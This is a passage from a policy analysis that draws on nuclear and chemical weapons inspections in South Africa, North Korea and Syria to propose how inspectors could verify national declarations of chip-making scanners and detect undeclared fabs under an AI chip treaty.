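Inspectors made four more visits and examined thousands of records, including reports on chemical losses inside the plant. By September 1993, the gap had shrunk to a size that ordinary record-keeping errors could explain, according to the IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993). The inspectors also concluded that the plant could not have made significantly more highly enriched uranium than South Africa had declared. Since November 1991, the agency had sent 22 missions and carried out more than 150 inspections at individual sites. It had still not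 resolved a similar gap at a second plant, which was a lower priority because it made low-enriched uranium.

South Africa's government announced its former bomb programme on 24 March 1993, a day after officials finished destroying the programme's documents. Inspectors had come close to discovering it. In 1992 they asked to see an air force range in the Kalahari desert, where officials showed them a metal building and described it as a store and workshop. The range also had two shafts that South Africa had prepared in the 1970s for nuclear tests. The inspectors correctly reported no evidence of a test, but their report doesn't mention the shafts.

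The uranium inventory was apparently complete even though the government was hiding what the uranium had been for. In the same way, a tool inventory could be complete while a government hid what its scanners had printed.

In January 1993, an American government report still raised "serious questions" about South Africa's compliance, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Said to Consider Plan to Buy S. Africa Uranium*. Cochran (1993), in *Highly Enriched Uranium Production for South African Nuclear Weapons*, estimated that the country had produced the equivalent of 735 kg of 90 percent enriched uranium, give or take 53 kg, possibly enough for 12 simple bombs. South Africa admitted making half that many. But Cochran thought the surplus was probably less enriched than South Africa wanted for its weapons, so his estimate doesn't show that the country hid any weapons.

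### North Korea's plutonium samples

North Korea submitted its first declaration on 4 May 1992. According to a United Nations account, the country showed inspectors less than 100 grams of plutonium and said this was all it had ever separated, and that it had done so in a single operation in 1990.

Inspectors sampled the plutonium and the waste from the same laboratory. Radioactive elements decay at known rates, so a sample's composition can show when the plutonium was separated. The plutonium and the waste didn't match as they should have, and the analyses pointed to several operations. The IAEA concluded that undeclared plutonium should exist but couldn't tell whether there were grams or kilograms of it.

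To find out, the agency wanted samples from two sites it thought were connected with nuclear waste. The IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993) recounts that inspectors briefly visited one of them in September 1992. They saw what looked like a one-storey building under military control, and the agency later learned that it had an underground level. North Korea refused to let them return, arguing that the sites were military and that the IAEA was using third-party information. On 1 April 1993 the agency's board found North Korea in non-compliance, without having established how much plutonium was missing.

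A year later North Korea began unloading fuel from its reactor. Measurements of selected fuel rods could have helped inspectors work out how much plutonium the reactor had made. The Los Angeles Times (1994) quotes the IAEA's Hans Blix warning that the opportunity to set rods aside "will be lost within days". North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon in 2006.

### Syria's chemical weapons

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in September 2013, a month after a nerve gas attack on Ghouta. The OPCW verified the destruction of all 27 production facilities Syria declared. Other countries destroyed all the declared chemicals Syria shipped out in 2014.

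Syria's declaration was still incomplete. The government amended it repeatedly as inspectors found gaps, but each amendment covered only part of what was missing. In December 2024, when rebels overthrew Bashar al-Assad, the head of the OPCW (2024) reported that 19 issues remained open after 11 years of work.

Syria's new government let inspectors search much more widely. Syria had declared 26 sites, but more than 100 others may have been involved in its chemical weapons programme, according to the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026). In May 2026 inspectors found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets at several of these sites. The United Nations' *‘Momentous Discovery’ Marks ‘Major Leap Forward’ in Accountability for Syria’s Chemical Weapons* reports that some of the rockets were of the type used at Ghouta. Syria's representative told the Security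 Council that his government had facilitated 32 visits and handed over more than 60,000 pages of documents.

Even a cooperative government can lose evidence. Syria reported 75 undeclared cylinders at a site near Aleppo, but they later disappeared from the site, and the army opened an investigation.

The OPCW restored Syria's voting rights in July 2026, according to Euronews' *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026). Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026) reports that OPCW inspectors verified the destruction of 42 of the newly found bombs in August. Syria announced the destruction of a first chemical missile in late November, according to Shatta's *La Syrie démantèle l’héritage des armes chimiques* (2026). The OPCW (2026) has begun a complete new inventory of the programme's sites, equipment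 and munitions. In its May report, the OPCW still could not accept Syria's 2013 declaration as accurate and complete.

### Why South Africa's declaration held up

| | South Africa | North Korea | Syria before December 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past records | Extensive, and opened on request | Inadequate | Full of gaps |
| Access to other sites | Every site the inspectors asked to see | Two key sites refused | Never enough to settle the main questions |
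| Physical evidence | Broadly supported the declaration | Contradicted it | Raised further questions |
| Result | Reasonable confidence after two years | Proof of a false declaration, but no figure | 19 of 26 issues still open after 11 years |

South Africa's government had already given up its bombs and wanted other countries to believe it. The inspectors' methods were good, but they depended on the government's cooperation. In North Korea, inspectors could use samples to show that the declaration was wrong, but they couldn't correct it without access. Correcting Syria's declaration took a change of government.

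Scanners don't leave radioactive waste, so chip inspectors would find it harder to catch a false declaration the way the IAEA caught North Korea's. The nearest equivalent to a plutonium sample is a finished chip. Engineers can cut one open, measure its features and often work out which company's process made it. If an AI chip didn't match any declared fab, inspectors would know the declaration was incomplete. But a government could keep its secret chips inside its own data centres, so inspectors would depend even more on records and access than they did in South Africa.

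### Matching foreign tools by serial number

Foreign scanners are the easiest part of a declaration to check, provided that inspectors compare serial numbers and not just totals. Suppose ASML's files show 345 immersion scanners delivered to a country, and the country declares 350 foreign ones. It seems to have declared more than it bought. Matching the serial numbers gives a different picture:

| Result | Scanners | Next step |
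|---|---|---|
| In ASML's deliveries to the country and in the declaration | 330 | Visit the machine |
| Declared, but ASML delivered it to another country | 20 | Check the resale with the former owner |
| Delivered to the country, but not declared | 15 | Ask for proof of export or scrapping |

The totals did not reveal that 15 machines were missing because the 20 second-hand imports offset them. If six of the 15 turn up in fabs abroad, and the owner proves that it stripped another five for parts by producing their lenses, four are still unexplained.

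Vendors' files show that a machine exists and where it first went. Customs records can show it crossing a border later, although a smuggler could ship it in pieces under another description. Service records can reveal an unreported resale, because the new owner may need the manufacturer's help. All three are weakest for a machine that a broker bought abroad and a fab then maintained without ASML.

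Matching therefore works best with ASML's worldwide list. If a scanner left a Korean fab in 2023 and hasn't reappeared anywhere, it would be unfair to count it against China without further evidence, but inspectors could keep its serial number on a list of unresolved cases.

### Reconstructing domestic production

For Chinese scanners, inspectors could follow the South African method by estimating what the factories could have produced and comparing that with the declaration. Aishengna dates only from August 2023, so inspectors would have far less history to examine than the 15 years in South Africa. They would also need the records of SMEE and Yuliangsheng, whose engineering teams Aishengna took in.

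A scanner factory should have work orders, test results, payroll records and delivery notes for each machine. Inspectors can check these against component counts. If the factory reported finishing no machines in a month when its electricity use rose and its installation engineers were all travelling, inspectors would ask why. A government could forge all these records, but they would have to agree with those of component makers and fabs, and inspectors would choose which months to examine.

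The machines keep records too. A scanner's software normally logs its exposures, and its laser counts pulses because parts wear out with use. A fab could replace the logs, but a new log in a worn machine would look suspicious.

Inspectors should also interview the people who assembled and installed the scanners, as the OPCW has done with Syria's former weapons experts. They could ask engineers separately how many machines they had worked on and in which cities. Engineers may be afraid to contradict their government, so matching answers wouldn't prove much, but an answer that named an undeclared site could be very valuable.

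Inspectors checking purchases of materials may learn more from delivery addresses than from quantities, because a small secret fab would use so little. Suppliers know where they send polishing fluids, spare pumps and blank wafers, and small but regular deliveries to an unfamiliar address would be worth investigating.

The IAEA was fortunate that South Africa had kept its old records. A chip treaty could require toolmakers, component makers and fabs in every member country to preserve their records from the day of signature, before declarations are due. Destroying records after that day would be a violation even if inspectors never found a hidden scanner.

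### Looking for undeclared fabs

Inspectors can also search for buildings with the power, water and gas supplies that a fab needs.

| Evidence | What it can establish | What it can't establish |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | A site uses more power, day and night, than its stated business needs | Whether the power runs a fab, a data centre or another factory |
| Water and wastewater | A site purifies a lot of water, or discharges chemicals used to develop photoresist | Which chips it makes, or whether it makes display panels instead |
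| Gas deliveries | A site with no declared scanner buys the neon mixture that DUV lasers use | Whether a declared fab is passing on some of its own supply |
| Satellite images | Where a building is, when construction began, and what cooling equipment and gas tanks stand outside | What happens inside, underground or in a converted factory |

These signs are most useful for detecting large fabs, which can draw 100 megawatts or more. A secret fab with a few scanners might need only a few megawatts, about as much as a data centre of 5,000 H100s, which Scher and Thiergart think a state could probably hide. A government could also put the secret fab next to a declared one, where its power and water use would be hard to distinguish from the declared fab's.

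The signs are more informative together. Many factories use a lot of electricity, but fewer also buy laser gas and purify large volumes of water. Scher and colleagues would similarly combine evidence from power consumption, supply-chain records, public information and state intelligence to locate existing AI chips.

This evidence gives inspectors a list of possible secret fabs but doesn't prove that any building is one. Most will turn out to be solar factories, display plants, laboratories or fabs for older chips. Inspectors could visit every building on the list and still miss a secret fab that isn't on it.

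### How many sites would inspectors have to visit?

Suppose inspectors have a list of 400 candidate sites, and four of them hide tools. If they choose n sites at random, the chance of finding at least one of the four is

1 − [(400 − n)(399 − n)(398 − n)(397 − n)] / (400 × 399 × 398 × 397)

The fraction is the chance that inspectors miss all four hidden sites. With 40 visits it is 65.5 percent, so inspectors have a 34.5 percent chance of finding at least one. Their chance of finding one rises to 68.5 percent with 100 visits and 90 percent with 175. If the government has put all its hidden tools in one place, inspectors have only a 10 percent chance of finding it with 40 visits, and they need 360 visits to reach 90 percent.

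This assumes that inspectors always recognise a hidden tool when they visit. If they missed it one time in five, the chance of finding at least one hidden site with 40 visits would fall to 28.4 percent. Even with 100 visits, the chance of reaching all four hidden sites is less than half a percent, though the first discovery would presumably lead to a much wider search.

Random visits that find nothing are still some evidence that a declaration is complete. Suppose inspectors initially see a 20 percent chance that a country has four hidden sites and an 80 percent chance that it has none. They should lower the 20 percent to about 14 percent after 40 such visits, and to about 7 percent after 100.

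Outside information can help more than extra visits. Suppose power data, gas deliveries and intelligence narrow the 400 candidates to a short list of 80. The benefit depends on how many of the hidden sites are on it:

| Where inspectors make 40 random visits | Chance of finding at least one hidden site |
|---|---|
| All 400 candidates | 34.5% |
| Short list with all four hidden sites | 94.2% |
| Short list with two of the four | 75.3% |
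| Short list with one of the four | 50% |
| Short list with none of them | 0% |

Even a short list with only one of the hidden sites gives inspectors a better chance of finding one than choosing from all 400 candidates. But a government could learn what puts a building on the list and avoid it, for example by generating power on site. Inspectors can guard against this by making 30 of their 40 visits to the short list and ten to the other 320 candidates. If all four hidden sites are on the short list, this split lowers the chance of finding one from 94.2 to 85.4 percent. If none of them is, it raises the chance from zero to 12 percent.

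Access is a bigger obstacle than staffing. Visiting all 400 sites once would take about a seventh as many inspections as the IAEA carries out in a year, but the MIRI draft limits each country to 20 challenge inspections a year. Twenty random visits would have only an 18.6 percent chance of finding at least one of the four sites. If inspectors picked the 20 at random from a short list of 80 that included all four, the chance would be 69.2 percent. A treaty should therefore either allow more routine random visits or reserve its few challenge inspections for sites with strong evidence against them.

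### Following up a tip

A challenge inspection needs less notice for scanners than for many other things. A fab that moved a scanner in a hurry would leave behind the machine's foundations, pipes and power connections. Inspectors who arrived within a day would have a good chance of seeing either the scanner or the place where it had stood.

North Korea's objections suggest that the treaty should say inspectors may use information from any government, and that labeling a building military doesn't exempt it from inspection. China objects to espionage in the name of verification, so it would probably resist the first provision. As a compromise, inspectors could check a foreign tip against power or delivery data before requesting a visit, so that the request rests partly on their own evidence.

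Frequent visits to suspect sites would also help. Baker notes that the IAEA investigates such sites much more often in countries with an Additional Protocol, where doing so is politically much easier. A country that receives several visits a year, and sees its rivals receive them too, has less reason to treat each one as an accusation. If it refuses a visit, the treaty could suspend its export-control relief until inspectors get in, without requiring them to prove what was inside.

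Whistleblowers could help find sites that satellite images and power bills would not reveal. A secret fab might need about 300 people who understood what it was for. If each had an independent 1 percent chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance of at least one report would be 95 percent. With a 0.1 percent chance each, it would be 26 percent. The real figure could be lower still, because a government would choose loyal staff and could punish their families. A treaty could offer rewards and resettlement abroad, but these would also attract false tips.

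### An amnesty for early corrections

Honest governments will make mistakes in a first declaration. Staff at a fab may overlook a scanner in storage, or two companies may each report the same machine. During the dispute with North Korea, the IAEA said that reporting errors were common and that closer investigation normally cleared them up. If a treaty punished every correction, officials who discovered an undeclared scanner would have a reason not to report it.

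The treaty could give each country 180 days to correct its declaration without penalty. To qualify, the country would have to report an undeclared machine before inspectors asked about it and include the machine's history. Otherwise, a government could hide ten scanners and admit to each one only when inspectors were about to find it. Syria's repeated amendments to its chemical weapons declaration show how long this process can continue.

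The amnesty would also need to cover how a company acquired its machines. Beijing would probably leave out scanners that Huawei bought through intermediaries if declaring them led to new American sanctions on Huawei or its suppliers. In return for an accurate count of scanners, Washington would have to promise not to use corrections as evidence of past export-control violations, which would anger members of Congress who want those violations punished.

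### How many missing tools could a treaty tolerate?

The IAEA bases its detection goals on how much material a bomb needs, which is disputed. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center, an American research group, has published an argument for cutting the agency's figures to about an eighth, which would lower the plutonium figure from 8 kg to 1 kg.

For scanners, the equivalent question is how soon hidden machines could produce a dangerous number of chips. If Q is that number, p is how many working chips one scanner makes in a year and n is the number of hidden scanners, the time in years is

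T = Q / (n × p)

Suppose 10,000 H100s would be dangerous and each secret processor is half as fast as an H100, so Q is 20,000. A slow, unreliable immersion scanner might make 14,400 working processors a year, which is 5 percent of the theoretical limit of 288,000. One hidden scanner would need about 17 months to make 20,000 processors, three would need less than six months, and ten about seven weeks. The first batch could take up to six months longer, because wafers spend that long in production.

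On these figures, a treaty could tolerate one hidden scanner if its other checks would expose a secret fab within a year, but none if they would take two years. This tolerance would shrink as training became more efficient. If efficiency tripled each year, the dangerous number of chips would fall to a ninth of its current level after two years, and one scanner could then produce that many in about two months.

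A scanner that inspectors can't account for isn't necessarily hidden, however. If a treaty treated every lost file as a violation, it would probably collapse in its first year. In the matching example, four of 345 deliveries, about 1 percent, remained unexplained. Some of those machines may have been scrapped years before anyone proposed a treaty. Inspectors could accept a few such cases if the machines were old, nobody had recently bought parts for them, and the search for undeclared fabs had found nothing.

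The treaty could still penalize a country for machines it can't account for. If the treaty capped chip production, it could count each missing scanner as a working one and reduce the country's allowance accordingly, until the owner produced the machine or proof of its destruction. A government that had scrapped the scanners would then have a reason to keep looking for that proof.

Inspectors could be less strict with etching and deposition machines. There are far more of them than scanners, the records of them are worse, and they are little use to a secret fab without a scanner. The IAEA likewise left South Africa's less sensitive plant until later. A 5 percent gap in the count of etching machines might be acceptable in the first few years, but the same gap among 350 scanners would be 17 or 18 machines, enough to equip a secret fab.
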